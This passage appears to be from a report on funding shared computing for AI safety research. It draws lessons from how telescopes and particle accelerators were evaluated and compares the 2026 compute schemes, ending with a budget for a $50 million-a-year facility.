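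The LHC offers some precedent for a machine's output growing much faster than its staff. Its detectors recorded 97 petabytes of data in 2023 and 252 in 2025, while CERN's staff and users each grew by only about 2%. But the detectors already recorded collisions automatically, and much of the increase came from running the machine for longer. CERN's fellows and graduates increased by 23% over the same period, though CERN does not link this to the data.

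Language models can also take over some support work. FAR.AI's advertisement included maintaining a bot that helps researchers with questions about the cluster, so FAR.AI evidently thought it still needed an engineer. Similarly, when researchers post their samples to light sources instead of travelling there, employees do work that the visitors would have done.

The number of people a cluster needs will depend largely on how long they take to check what agents produce. If a researcher has T hours a year for checking, each experiment takes c hours to check, and each uses g GPU-hours, the most computing she can supervise is

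G = g × T / c

Suppose a researcher spends 1,000 hours a year checking an agent's experiments, and each experiment takes four hours to check and uses 500 GPU-hours, including the computing that runs the agent. She can supervise 250 experiments a year, which use 125,000 GPU-hours. About 7.1 million of the cluster's GPU-hours are used each year, so it would need 57 such researchers, slightly more than the particle physics ratio suggests. It would need only 14 if checking an experiment took one hour, and about 230 if it took two working days.

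Larger experiments also reduce the number of researchers needed, since checking a run that uses 5,000 GPU-hours may take no longer than checking one that uses 500. But a funder could then meet the ratio by encouraging larger experiments, even if researchers learned no more from them.

Agents can probably do much of the checking when an experiment has a clear right answer, such as whether a detection method found a planted flaw. They will save less time when someone has to judge the experiment's design. They may also add work for support engineers, who would have to stop faulty jobs that an agent keeps resubmitting and block agents from data they should not see.

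A funder can measure how long researchers spend checking agents' results before it buys a cluster. It could give a few groups agents and rented GPUs for three months, ask the researchers to log their checking hours, and have outsiders recheck a random sample of the results. The recheck matters because researchers under pressure could log fewer hours by checking less carefully, which would make the cluster appear to need fewer people than it does.

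## Measuring what the capital produced

A cluster can have good engineers, a fair queue and racks that run all year, and still produce little that anyone learns from. Facilities usually address this concern by counting papers. Astronomers have done this for decades, and their results depend heavily on how they count.

### Papers per telescope

Telescopes of similar size publish at very different rates. *Paper Productivity of Ground-based Large Optical Telescopes from 2000 to 2009* (Kim, 2011) compared five observatories. In 2009, the number of papers per telescope was 135 at Keck (two telescopes), 109 at Europe's Very Large Telescope (four), 107 at Subaru (one) and 93 at Gemini (two). The Hobby-Eberly Telescope produced five, although its mirror is larger than all of the others except Keck's. Kim concluded that an observatory can publish more by having several telescopes of the same kind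 in one place and more instruments on each. That is plausible, but five observatories are too few to separate the effect of instruments from that of other factors, such as the number of astronomers with access.

Dividing output by cost adds further problems. *Scientific impact of large telescopes* reviews work by Leverington, who found that four-metre telescopes were about 50% more cost-effective per paper than two-metre ones, and that up to 1994 ground-based optical telescopes were two to three times as cost-effective as space telescopes. But Hubble had been in orbit for only about four years by then, and its output kept rising steeply until 1998. *The Research Productivity of Small Telescopes and Space Telescopes* divided papers from 1995 by the area of each telescope's mirror, since cost often rises with area. A satellite with a 45-centimetre mirror came first, but a square metre of mirror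 costs far more in orbit than on a mountain, so this measure makes satellites look more cost-effective than they are.

*Instruments on large optical telescopes* (2016) counts upgrades and archives as part of operation. Even when the costs are right and include these, the number of papers partly reflects how popular a subject is, because a busy subject produces many papers and citations whichever telescope its astronomers use.

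### What others did with Hubble's data

STScI keeps an unusually detailed record of papers that use its data. *The Impact of the MAST Data Archive* (Shaw, Novacescu and colleagues, 2025) describes the process. Software searches nearly 40 journals for the names of telescopes, and staff read the passages it finds, because only about 3,500 of the 8,000 articles that match each year actually refer to one of the missions. A paper counts only if its authors analysed the data. When two teams rechecked samples of these decisions, about 5% were wrong.

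By the end of 2024, astronomers had published 22,604 papers using Hubble data. Most new papers now come from people who used archived data and had no part in the original observations. Shaw and colleagues put the ratio of archival papers to papers by the original teams at more than three to one in their summary, but only at more than two to one in their detailed discussion. *Hubble Space Telescope Science Metrics* found that 654 of the 1,870 papers from 2000 to 2003, or 35%, were purely archival. The shift is large on either ratio, although the recent ratios are not quite comparable with the 35% because they also include papers that combine a team's own data with other people's.

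The record also shows which kinds of project led to the most papers. Hubble's time comes in orbits of the Earth, and Treasury programmes are surveys that STScI selects partly because other astronomers will be able to use the data:

| Type of programme | Number | Median papers per programme | Median papers per orbit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treasury | 49 | 80 | 0.44 |
| Large | 308 | 15 | 0.13 |
| Medium | 468 | 8 | 0.17 |
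| Small | 1,210 | 6 | 0.28 |
| Very small | 4,146 | 3 | 0.67 |

Very small programmes look the most efficient partly because of how papers are counted. A paper that uses data from several programmes counts in full for each of them, so a programme of two orbits gets as much credit from it as one of two hundred. One archival paper used data from 1,652 programmes. In total there are more than 50,000 paper-programme pairs, or more than two per paper on average.

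Treasury programmes yield over three times as many papers per orbit as other large programmes. This difference is harder to dismiss, because both kinds of programme use a lot of time. Planning for reuse probably explains some of it. STScI also often gave Treasury teams money to prepare their data for others. But Shaw and colleagues moved a few famous early surveys, including the Hubble Deep Field, into the Treasury group, which may have raised its figures a little.

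Archival papers are better evidence of Hubble's value than papers by the original team, because the team has to publish something to justify its observing time, while outsiders could have chosen other data. But we can't tell from the number of archival papers what the outsiders would have done without Hubble. Some would have written equally good papers with another telescope, while others needed ultraviolet observations that no telescope on the ground can make.

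Papers and citations can take years to accumulate. Half of Hubble's programmes produced their first paper within about a year and a half of the last observation, and 80% within 3.8 years. About 12% of the programmes through mid-2022 have produced no papers. Citations are slower still, since some papers take more than twenty years to collect 80% of their current total. The most cited tenth of papers receives half of all citations, and nobody can reliably identify those papers in their first ten years.

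### Two nearly identical accelerators

In 1978 John Irvine and Ben Martin of the University of Sussex began asking what Britain had got for its spending on big science. Scientists normally judge research by peer review, but in a field with a few huge machines, nearly every expert uses either the machine under review or its rival, so Irvine and Martin wanted evidence that an outsider could check.

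They called their approach the method of converging partial indicators. Each indicator is "partial" because it reflects more than the quality of the science, such as a laboratory's habit of splitting results into many papers. They therefore compared only similar facilities, used several indicators, and trusted a result only where the indicators agreed. Their first main paper, *Assessing Basic Research* (1983), tried this on four radio observatories. Papers per researcher, citations per paper, the number of highly cited papers and the opinions of other astronomers gave fairly consistent results.

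Particle physics offered an even closer match. CERN's Proton Synchrotron started in 1959 and the Alternating Gradient Synchrotron at Brookhaven in 1960, with similar energies. Irvine and Martin (1985), in *Evaluating Big Science*, compared their papers and interviewed 182 physicists from 11 countries, most of whom rated the machines out of ten:

| Indicator | CERN | Brookhaven |
|---|---|---|
| Citations per paper, early 1960s | 1.9 | 8.0 |
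| Papers cited at least 15 times in a year, 1961–64 | 9 | 24 |
| Papers cited at least 15 times in a year, 1965–68 | 46 | 42 |
| Papers cited at least 30 times in a year, 1965–68 | 1 | 12 |
| Physicists' rating for discoveries | 6.9 | 9.2 |
| Physicists' rating for precise measurement | 8.5 | 7.2 |

CERN published more papers than Brookhaven, but Brookhaven made all three of the major discoveries that were within reach of both laboratories' accelerators in the early 1960s. One was the finding that there are two types of neutrino. About half of the physicists who discussed the reasons said that Americans had taken more risks. Over half blamed CERN's need to satisfy twelve member states, which made its choice of experiments slow and cautious.

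The indicators gave conflicting results on which machine was better overall, and became consistent only after Irvine and Martin separated discovery from precise measurement. That separation was reasonable but required judgement. The indicators were also not independent, because a physicist asked to rate a machine will remember its famous papers. Martin (1996), in *The Use of Multiple Indicators in the Assessment of Basic Research*, accepts that indicators overlap but argues that using several is still more reliable than using one.

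The comparison is useful to a funder because each machine shows what physicists could have done with the other. It suggests that CERN had the equipment to make the discoveries it missed, and missed them because of how it chose experiments. It also suggests that physicists would have made those three discoveries when they did even without CERN's machine, which mostly added better measurements. The study can't show what physics would have lost if neither machine had existed.

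A later pair of accelerators shows the risk of building the second machine of a kind. CERN's Super Proton Synchrotron opened in 1976, four years after a similar accelerator at Fermilab. Papers from the CERN machine averaged 12.7 citations each in 1978 and fewer than four in 1981. Irvine and Martin thought the two machines had by then done most of the important work at that energy.

Some scientists opposed the project. Martin recalls that a threat of legal action delayed the 1983 paper, but he does not say who made it. Many scientists thought outsiders could not judge research at all. Critics also accused Irvine and Martin of wanting officials to follow the numbers mechanically. The two denied this and said the numbers should supplement peer review.

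A more useful objection was that a funder can't tell from past performance which new machine to buy. Irvine and Martin responded by asking which causes of past success would persist, and rated planned accelerators on thirteen criteria. They expected CERN to solve the technical problems of its new proton-antiproton collider, but doubted that Brookhaven could mass-produce the magnets for its own collider. Physicists using CERN's machine found two new particles in 1983, the year Brookhaven's project ended after $200 million had been spent on it. Two correct forecasts are weak evidence that the method works, but it was cheap. Irvine and Martin estimated that updating the figures for every major accelerator would cost $5,000 to $10,000 a year.

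By their own account, most scientists came to accept the figures but disagreed about what they meant. Few analysts copied the method. Martin examined 121 empirical articles in the field's main journal and found that two thirds used only one or two indicators, most often a count of papers, because these were the easiest to get.

### Why cost per paper misleads

Suppose a funder ignores this advice and simply divides a facility's cost by its papers. Hallonsten (2014), in *How expensive is Big Science?*, did so to show how absurd the results are. He took three facilities, added up everything each had spent on construction and operation by the end of its third full year, and divided by all the papers it had reported (costs in 2012 dollars):

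| Facility | End of third year | Total cost | Papers | Cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERN's first accelerators | 1960 | $558 million | 274 | $2.0 million |
| ESRF, the light source in Grenoble | 1997 | $1,158 million | 1,499 | $0.8 million |
| SLAC's X-ray laser | 2012 | $1,096 million | 115 | $9.5 million |

By this measure the X-ray laser was twelve times as wasteful as the ESRF, but it could run only one experiment at a time, while the ESRF was running 27 at once by 1997. The laser was also a new kind of machine that allowed experiments nobody could do elsewhere, whereas the ESRF improved on an established design.

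The ESRF's total includes 348 papers from before it opened. Leaving them out raises its cost per paper by 30%, to about $1.0 million. The choice of period matters even more. In the laser's third year, spending was $128 million and 58 papers were added, or $2.2 million per paper, less than a quarter of the average to that point. A funder that judged the laser early would have divided the whole construction cost among very few papers.

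Hallonsten also asks whether the research would have appeared without the facility. Users bring their own ideas, samples and salaries, and a light source contributes perhaps one essential measurement. Each paper therefore costs more than his figures show, because universities pay the rest, and the facility can't take full credit for it. Yet facilities have good reason to claim as many papers as possible, and users have to report theirs to remain eligible for more time. Hallonsten later described this as a general difficulty in evaluating such facilities, because they provide the resources and other people produce the results.

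He concludes that paper counts are irrelevant for judging a whole facility and that experts should assess the science itself. The first claim goes too far, because a sudden fall in one facility's papers is worth investigating, and Irvine and Martin's comparison shows that counts can be informative when the machines are alike. But a safety funder would repeat the mistake if it used paper counts to compare a cluster that serves fifty small projects with one that trains a single large model.

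### Putting a price on the benefits

Economists have tried to value benefits in money instead of counting papers. *Forecasting the Socio-Economic Impact of the Large Hadron Collider* (Florio, Forte and Sirtori, 2016) identified four groups who benefit directly: scientists, students and young researchers, companies in the supply chain, and members of the public who visit CERN or follow its work. It estimated costs and benefits from 1993 to 2025. Many of the inputs were uncertain, so the study gave the most important ones a range of values and used a Monte Carlo method, which repeats the calculation many times with values drawn at random from those ranges. The result is a probability distribution that shows how likely the benefits are to exceed the costs.

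A distribution is more honest than a single figure, but it reflects only the uncertainty that the economists put into it. The hardest part is estimating what would have happened without the collider. A student who learned to analyse collider data may earn more as a result, but someone able to do that work would probably have done well after another kind of training. A company that sold magnets to CERN might have used the same engineers to fill another order. A cost-benefit study has to make assumptions about these alternatives because nobody can observe them. A university research programme of the European Investment Bank, rather than CERN, funded the project that produced an earlier version of the study, *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the Large Hadron Collider to 2025 and beyond* (2015).

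The same method could give a safety cluster a good score for the wrong reasons. If young researchers learned to run large experiments on it and then took well-paid jobs making AI systems more capable, their higher salaries would count as a benefit.

The funder wants to reduce risk, a benefit that is almost impossible to price. The fourteen-rack cluster costs $26 million a year. For an accident that would cause $10 billion of damage, a year's work on the cluster would break even if it lowered the chance of the accident by 0.26 percentage points. A reduction of 0.01 points would be worth $1 million, and a reduction of one point would be worth $100 million. No available evidence shows which reduction is realistic, so the calculated return would mainly reflect the number the analyst chose.

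A computing centre can more easily report a high return by valuing its hours at market prices. The cluster then returns about $2.50 for every dollar spent, because renting the same hours on demand would cost two and a half times as much. But this method would give the same return if every experiment failed. It also counts hours that most researchers would not have rented with their own money.

### Measures for safety research

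Paper counts are an even weaker measure for AI safety than for astronomy. A good astronomy paper helps people understand the sky, which is what most astronomers want. Safety researchers want AI systems to do less harm, and a paper may not affect any system. A paper showing that a popular detection method fails could be worth more than ten reporting small improvements to it. Researchers share some of the most useful findings privately with a developer and never publish them. More citations can even mean less safety, if most of them come from people using a safety technique to make models more capable.

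Reuse is probably the easiest good measure. A facility that releases models, datasets or tests can count the projects that use them, following STScI's rule that nobody on the new project worked on the original. Downloads are a poor substitute because people download things they never use. Software can search for mentions, but STScI's experience suggests that a person should check them. The facility should also record indirect use, such as a test that someone built from its data. STScI often misses indirect use when astronomers work from a published catalogue. The terms of release will affect the amount of reuse, as they did for the genes that Celera sequenced first.

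Adoption by developers is a closer measure of reduced risk. A facility could list each method that a company has used on a released model, with the date and the decision it affected. A company might adopt a method because it is cheap or looks responsible, so a record that a test delayed a release or changed a model is much stronger evidence than a mention in a safety report. The facility should also ask what the company would have used instead. If the company's own staff would have developed the same method three months later, the facility made it available three months sooner. Companies may not answer candidly, but it would be persuasive if two competitors independently adopted the same method.

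Replication shows whether the results are right. Suppose repeating an experiment takes an engineer two weeks and 500 GPU-hours. That would cost about $13,400 at the cluster's prices, so thirty replications a year would cost about $400,000, or 1.5% of the budget. If 21 of the thirty succeeded, the true success rate would probably lie between 52% and 83%. That is precise enough to reveal a serious problem, but not to rank research groups. Running the same code on the same model would only catch simple mistakes, so some replications should use a different model. The funder should mostly choose results that others already rely on, and pick a few others at random.

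These measures are most informative together, for the reason Irvine and Martin gave. They are also harder to manipulate together, since a group can publish more papers more easily than it can get strangers to reuse its work and reproduce its results. Suppose many researchers use a facility's deliberately flawed models, and the detection methods they develop replicate well, but no AI developer adopts any of them. The developers may be ignoring good work, or the planted flaws may be unlike real ones. The funder couldn't tell which from the measures alone, but would know to ask the developers.

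### Projects just above and below the line

None of those measures shows what the researchers would have done without the computing. A funder can estimate this by comparing projects that narrowly won an allocation with projects that narrowly lost. If reviewers ranked 60 proposals and funded the top 30, numbers 26 to 30 are probably much like numbers 31 to 35, especially since other reviewers might have reversed them. A later difference between the two groups is then mostly due to the allocation. The small lottery suggested earlier for projects near the cut-off would make the comparison more reliable.

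The funder should follow rejected applicants as carefully as successful ones. Some will have rented GPUs, while others will have run a smaller experiment or given up. If most of them found computing elsewhere and did equally well, the facility is adding little, even if its own users publish impressive work. Judges who don't know which projects were accepted could rate both groups' results two years later. Comparing citations would be a mistake, because one very popular paper could decide the outcome.

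The main difficulty is the small number of projects. Suppose a fraction p of losers and q of winners produce a result that the judges consider useful. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard, the funder needs about

n = 7.84 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

projects in each group. If 30% of losers and 50% of winners succeed, n is about 90. With ten projects on each side of the line every year, the answer would take nine years. If the figures were 20% and 70%, n would be 12, and the funder would have its answer from little more than one year's projects. A small field can therefore detect only a very large effect quickly. Several funders could get there sooner by using the same judges and pooling their results.

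The comparison also covers only projects near the cutoff for receiving computing time. The best proposals may gain far more from the computing, and the funder has no similar rejected proposals to compare them with. Funded projects that release their models and data will also help the rejected ones, so the comparison understates the allocation's value. A small difference would therefore be a reason not to add racks for the next projects on the list, but it would not justify closing the facility.

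## Shared computing for AI safety research in 2026

In 2026, AI safety researchers could already get computing from several shared schemes, but these were small. The largest scheme, from the chip company NVIDIA, had been promised but was not yet running.

### A cluster for safety researchers

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit in San Francisco, lends GPUs to outside researchers for free. In September 2025 it had 256 A100s, a chip that NVIDIA introduced in 2020, and a team to help users. All 32 servers were in Oracle's cloud, according to *CAIS Compute Cluster Resources and Documentation*, so the center probably rents them. By the end of 2024 the cluster had supported about 350 researchers and 109 papers, and the center counted 77 papers in that year alone.

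In April 2025 the Center for AI Safety was taking no applications for its GPU cluster, which it intended mainly for professors because capacity was limited, according to its *Applications for CAIS Compute Cluster*. By September it accepted new outside users only if they had an AI safety grant from Schmidt Sciences, the science funder that Eric and Wendy Schmidt founded. This means the centre doesn't have to judge every team itself, but researchers without such a grant can use the cluster only as collaborators on someone else's project.

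By November 2026 the centre listed only 80 A100s, and the reason is unclear. It may have been short of money. Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety exit grant October 2023* (2023) records a final $1.87 million from that funder, now called Coefficient Giving, enough for about a year of operations. But the centre still had all 256 GPUs two years later, so the end of that support can't be the whole explanation. If the centre rents the machines, it may have signed a smaller contract when the old one ran out. At an assumed $1 per GPU-hour, 256 A100s would cost $2.2 million a year and 80 would cost $0.7 million.

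Eighty A100s have 6.4 terabytes of memory in total, about as much as 22 B300s. Fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model by the usual method takes at least fourteen A100s. The larger cluster could run 18 such jobs at once, and the smaller one can run five.

Under the Center for AI Safety's rules of November 2025, staff approve each project in advance, and its leader can initially add up to four collaborators. Projects have no limit on GPU-hours. The Slurm scheduler ranks jobs by fair share, waiting time and size, giving lower priority to jobs that need many GPUs, whereas Oak Ridge favors large jobs. Jobs stop after 48 hours unless staff agree to a longer run. Even with all 256 GPUs, a 48-hour job gets only about 12,000 GPU-hours, so the cluster is better suited to fine-tuning and evaluations than to training a large model from scratch.

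The centre also warns that GPUs may be impossible to reserve in the weeks before the deadlines of the main machine learning conferences. It reviews projects in February, June and October, just after those deadlines, and grants access for one or two periods of about four months. New teams can start while the queue is short, but every period ends just after a deadline, which probably makes the next rush worse.

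The centre excludes work that improves AI systems' general capabilities, even if it also makes them safer. This is a sensible rule for a safety funder, but staff will sometimes find it hard to apply. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably could count as either safety or capabilities work.

### Many researchers on one model

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) gives researchers access to a model that is already running, so they don't need to run it on their own machines. Northeastern University developed it with the supercomputing centre at the University of Illinois, whose Delta machine provides the GPUs, according to NDIF's *The Fabric*. Granted AI puts NDIF's National Science Foundation funding at $9 million.

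*NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) explains how the sharing works. A researcher writes ordinary Python code that names the internal signals she wants to read or change. Software on her computer records these steps without running them and sends them to NDIF. The server runs them at the right points while the model processes her text, then returns only the values she asked to keep. In one example, setting three of a model's neurons to a high value reversed the meaning of its output, so it might produce "lie" instead of "truth".

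Several researchers can share one copy of the model, so none of them has to load hundreds of gigabytes of parameters for an experiment that may take less than a second.

NDIF is a small facility. In June 2026 it had eight H200s and 24 older A40s, according to NDIF's *Cracking open AI's black box*. It kept two Llama models loaded, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, and offered two much larger models, the largest Llama model and DeepSeek R1, that it apparently loads on request. Each H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so eight have about 1.1 terabytes. The largest Llama model takes up 810 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, which leaves no room for R1. DeepSeek had released R1 in January 2025, well over a year earlier.

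Anyone with an American research affiliation or collaborator can open a free NDIF account. NDIF asks users to cite it but does not require them to publish. It lists more than 110 papers, but some are by people who ran its software on their own GPUs, so the number is a poor measure of what the shared machines contributed.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues also give some evidence that safety researchers lack suitable equipment. They examined 184 interpretability papers and recorded how well the largest open model in each performed on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores 25%. Of the papers since February 2023, 60.6% studied only models that scored below 40%, although much better open models were available. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues suggest that engineering difficulties partly explain this. That is plausible, since a model with 530 billion parameters needs a terabyte of GPU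 memory just to run. But many researchers may have chosen small models because experiments on them are quicker and easier to interpret.

### Computing that companies pay for

Britain's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, which offers researchers both money and computing. In February 2026 it had £27 million for about 60 projects, an average of about £450,000 each, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost*. Public bodies in Britain, Canada and Australia support it, as do OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and several charities. Projects usually get between £50,000 and £1 million, with computing optional, according to OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*.

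On 14 October 2026 NVIDIA pledged computing "valued at $250 million" to British research on the safety and security of AI agents, at $50 million a year for five years. Most of it will go to the wider research community and the rest to laboratories at Oxford, University College London and Imperial College. NVIDIA will pay British cloud companies to provide the machines, but as of October it had not yet chosen the companies or agreed the terms.

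The amount of computing in the $50 million pledge could vary fourfold depending on the price NVIDIA uses. The pledge would cover 5.4 million B300 GPU-hours at the on-demand price of $9.32 per hour, 10 million at the reserved price of $5.02, and 22 million at $2.26, the estimated cost to a very large owner. The British government should therefore ask NVIDIA to commit to a number of GPU-hours on a named chip.

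Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, offers a smaller sum. Its *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) describes awards of up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, the company's fine-tuning service, for safety research on open models. Even if fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model cost $600, ten times the earlier estimate, the largest award would pay for about 80 runs, which is plenty for many studies.

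### What a donor of computing can influence

Companies that donate computing influence research mainly by choosing which topics the computing can be used for. NVIDIA's gift is for work on AI agents, and some of the projects will use its own security software. Thinking Machines Lab released two open models shortly before announcing its grants, and the first group of topics it suggests is about making open models safer to release. Independent researchers would want to study many of these questions anyway. But a researcher who can get free GPUs for only one of two topics will often choose that one, even if she thinks the other is more important.

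A donor may also affect what researchers publish without asking for anything. Someone who finds a serious flaw in the donor's product may hesitate to publicise it just before her credits are due for renewal. It is hard to know how often this happens, because the evidence would be papers that were never written. Unlike a cash donor, a company that donates computing may also be able to see experiments before the researchers publish them, if they run on its own service.

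OpenAI says that its $7.5 million for the Alignment Project does not influence how the institute selects projects. The timing makes this credible for the current round, because the money funded more of the proposals that experts had already reviewed. The timing offers less protection against influence in later rounds. OpenAI provided about a fifth of the £27 million, so if it stopped giving, the institute would lose enough funding for about twelve average projects. The institute could survive that loss because it has many other backers, whereas NVIDIA's own scheme would end if NVIDIA withdrew.

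Governments may find it hard to press a donor for better terms. CNA's *Nvidia pledges $250 million to UK AI safety research* notes that Britain wants to become a global centre for AI governance and security. That gives ministers a reason to keep NVIDIA happy. The simplest protection is to ask for cash. If a company will give only computing, the recipient should choose the projects itself, let researchers use any software, and agree in writing that they can publish criticism of the donor. A short delay in publication to let a company fix a security flaw would be reasonable.

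### One organisation with its own budget

Resolution, a new nonprofit that works on AI alignment, has a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving. At the exchange rate OpenAI used for its gift, that is more than four times the Alignment Project's fund. Resolution gets $108 million as a base, and the other $52 million depends on how well its hiring goes and how much computing it needs, so Coefficient Giving did not have to decide in advance whether researchers or GPUs would be scarcer. It took six weeks from the first conversation to confirm the grant.

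Resolution plans to buy tokens for AI systems that help with theoretical work, and GPUs for small and medium experiments. It has ruled out large training runs, the service that is hardest to buy outside a shared facility. The lack of demand from one of the field's best-funded groups is evidence against such a facility. But Resolution concentrates on theory and rigorous experiments, and other groups may have different needs.

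A single organisation can move GPUs between projects without asking an outside panel, but researchers elsewhere get little benefit because Resolution has only a small budget for grants to other groups. One funder's judgement of one team also determines how the whole $160 million is spent.

Berkeley has tried both shared and separate computing on a smaller scale. Open Philanthropy gave Hofvarpnir Studios $1.44 million over three years to build and maintain a cluster for Jacob Steinhardt's laboratory, to be shared with another Berkeley group, the Center for Human-Compatible AI. According to Open Philanthropy, a separate $1.13 million went towards a cluster for that centre alone, other computing, and a part-time administrator. In May 2025 Steinhardt's laboratory received $2.59 million over three years to buy its own computing (Good Ventures, *UC Berkeley*, 2025). At $1.70 an hour, the price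 of a one-year H100 contract that October, the money would rent about 58 GPUs continuously for three years, which suggests that a well-funded academic laboratory can expect to use dozens of GPUs.

### The schemes compared

A dash means unknown.

| Scheme | Hardware | Who decides | Time to access | Support | Duty to publish | Independence from AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety cluster | Oracle's cloud | The centre's staff | — | Dedicated team | No, but teams report progress | High |
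| Alignment Project | — | AI Security Institute | By funding round | Mentoring by the institute's scientists | — | Medium, as several companies help fund it |
| NVIDIA pledge | British cloud companies | — | Terms still open in October 2026 | — | — | Low |
| Tinker credits | Thinking Machines Lab's service | Thinking Machines Lab | — | — | — | Low |
| NDIF | University of Illinois | Open to eligible users | After free sign-up | Workshops and an online forum | No, but users should cite it | High, but it needs models that companies release |
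| Resolution | Its own choice | Its own managers | Six weeks to win the grant | Its own engineers | — | High, with one charitable funder |

NDIF is the most distinctive of these schemes, because the others mostly provide things that a group with enough cash could buy for itself.

### What $50 million a year would buy

Suppose a funder had $50 million a year, the same sum as NVIDIA's pledge but in cash, and wanted to build a facility for safety researchers anywhere. It could reserve B300s at $5.02 an hour, the median price in Sarı's survey. The budget might be:

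| Item | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| 20 staff at $300,000 each | $6 million |
| Training for 200 users at $5,000 each | $1 million |
| Reserve | $5 million |
| 864 B300s, reserved for the year | $38 million |

Six of the staff would run the machines, eight would help researchers, and six would make the facility's own models and datasets. The reserve would pay for urgent work and for credits to test companies' new private models. If the funder kept it for a price rise instead, it would cover a 13% increase in the rent.

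The 864 GPUs provide 7.6 million hours a year. At 80% utilisation, researchers would use about 6.1 million of them:

| Use | Share | GPU-hours | What it would provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick small awards | 10% | 0.6 million | 300 awards of 2,000 hours |
| Reviewed large awards | 50% | 3.0 million | 60 awards of 50,000 hours |
| Central production | 40% | 2.4 million | Shared models, training checkpoints and evaluations |

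To get a small award of about $10,000, a team would send a one-page plan, and staff would check within a week that it was feasible and safe. Reviewers would choose about twenty large awards in each of three rounds a year, and applicants would first need results from a small award. The funder could hold these rounds just after the main conference deadlines, as the Center for AI Safety does, but should let projects end at different times of year.

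The central staff could use about 470,000 GPU-hours to train two models with 70 billion parameters and publish checkpoints from each. Keeping ten trillion-parameter models loaded for interpretability researchers would take another 700,000 GPU-hours. The remaining compute would be enough to run 5,000 evaluations on each of 50 new open models, at five GPU-hours per run. Making deliberately flawed models would use almost no additional compute.

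These awards would be very generous for a field of this size. The number of small awards the facility would make in one year is almost equal to the number of researchers the Center for AI Safety's cluster had supported by the end of 2024. If three researchers spent half a year on each large award, their salaries would total $27 million, which would have to come from another grant. The ratio of spending on salaries to spending on computing would then be close to the ratio of spending on research to spending on machines in American particle physics.

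The 2026 shortage would also make this many B300s hard to find, so the funder would probably have to start with a smaller cluster or older chips.

### The assumption that matters most

GPU-hours are useful only if they lead to results that researchers would not have got otherwise. Suppose a large award raises a project's chance of producing a useful result from 30% to 50%, as in the earlier example of projects near the cut-off. Sixty awards would produce 12 additional results a year. The large awards account for half of the facility's work, or $25 million, so each additional result costs about $2.1 million.

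Each row below changes one assumption and keeps the others the same:

| Assumption | Range | Large awards | Additional useful results |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU price | $6.94 to $3.63 an hour | 44 to 84 | 9 to 17 |
| Utilisation | 60% to 90% | 45 to 68 | 9 to 14 |
| Staff | 40 to 10 people | 51 to 65 | 10 to 13 |
| Reserve | $10 million to none | 53 to 69 | 11 to 14 |
| Rise in the chance of success | 5 to 50 percentage points | 60 | 3 to 30 |

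The price range allows for a 38% change in either direction, because the price of a one-year H100 contract rose by that much between October 2025 and March 2026. Even a change that large affects the cost of each additional result much less than how far the computing raises a project's chance of success. Each additional result costs over $8 million if an award raises that chance by five percentage points, and about $0.8 million if it raises it by fifty.

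The last range is wide because we have no good evidence to narrow it. The funder could learn more by giving out the first awards on rented GPUs and tracking the applicants who narrowly missed an award. It should not treat the table as a reason to cut staff. Hiring fewer engineers would leave money for more awards, but more projects would probably fail, and the staff row does not account for those failures.

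### The case against building it

The best argument against the facility is that researchers would do more with the same money in cash. Steinhardt's laboratory got about $860,000 a year for computing, so $50 million would pay for 58 grants of that size. If the grants could also pay for salaries, each group could decide whether it needed GPUs or another researcher. The funder would not need twenty engineers, who might otherwise work for those groups. It would also avoid a $38 million contract that it must pay even if few researchers use the facility.

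Much good safety research also needs little computing. In one paper that the Center for AI Safety highlights from work on its cluster, researchers reduced the rate at which Meta's Llama 2 refused harmful requests to below 1%, on a budget of a few hundred dollars. A facility that gives out 50,000 GPU-hours at a time would not help a team with an idea like that, and might even encourage the team to design a larger experiment than it needs.

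Existing schemes further weaken the case for a new facility. If NVIDIA keeps its promise, British researchers will have computing worth $50 million a year from about 2027, and American academics already have NDIF and the general public programmes. A new facility might then attract projects that would have gone ahead without it. Researchers in other countries would gain more, but the funder could give them cash or vouchers instead.

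Cash, like vouchers, buys fewer GPU-hours at on-demand prices than it would under a yearly contract. But the funder could recover much of the difference by negotiating a bulk discount for all its grantees, without running a facility or reviewing their experiments.

The argument for cash is weaker against central production, because no single group has much reason to train a model for everyone else to study, or to keep ten very large models loaded for other people's experiments. Central production would cost about $17 million a year, including its six staff but not the engineers who run the machines. A funder that decided against the awards could still pay for it, and could begin by giving NDIF enough GPUs to host newer models.
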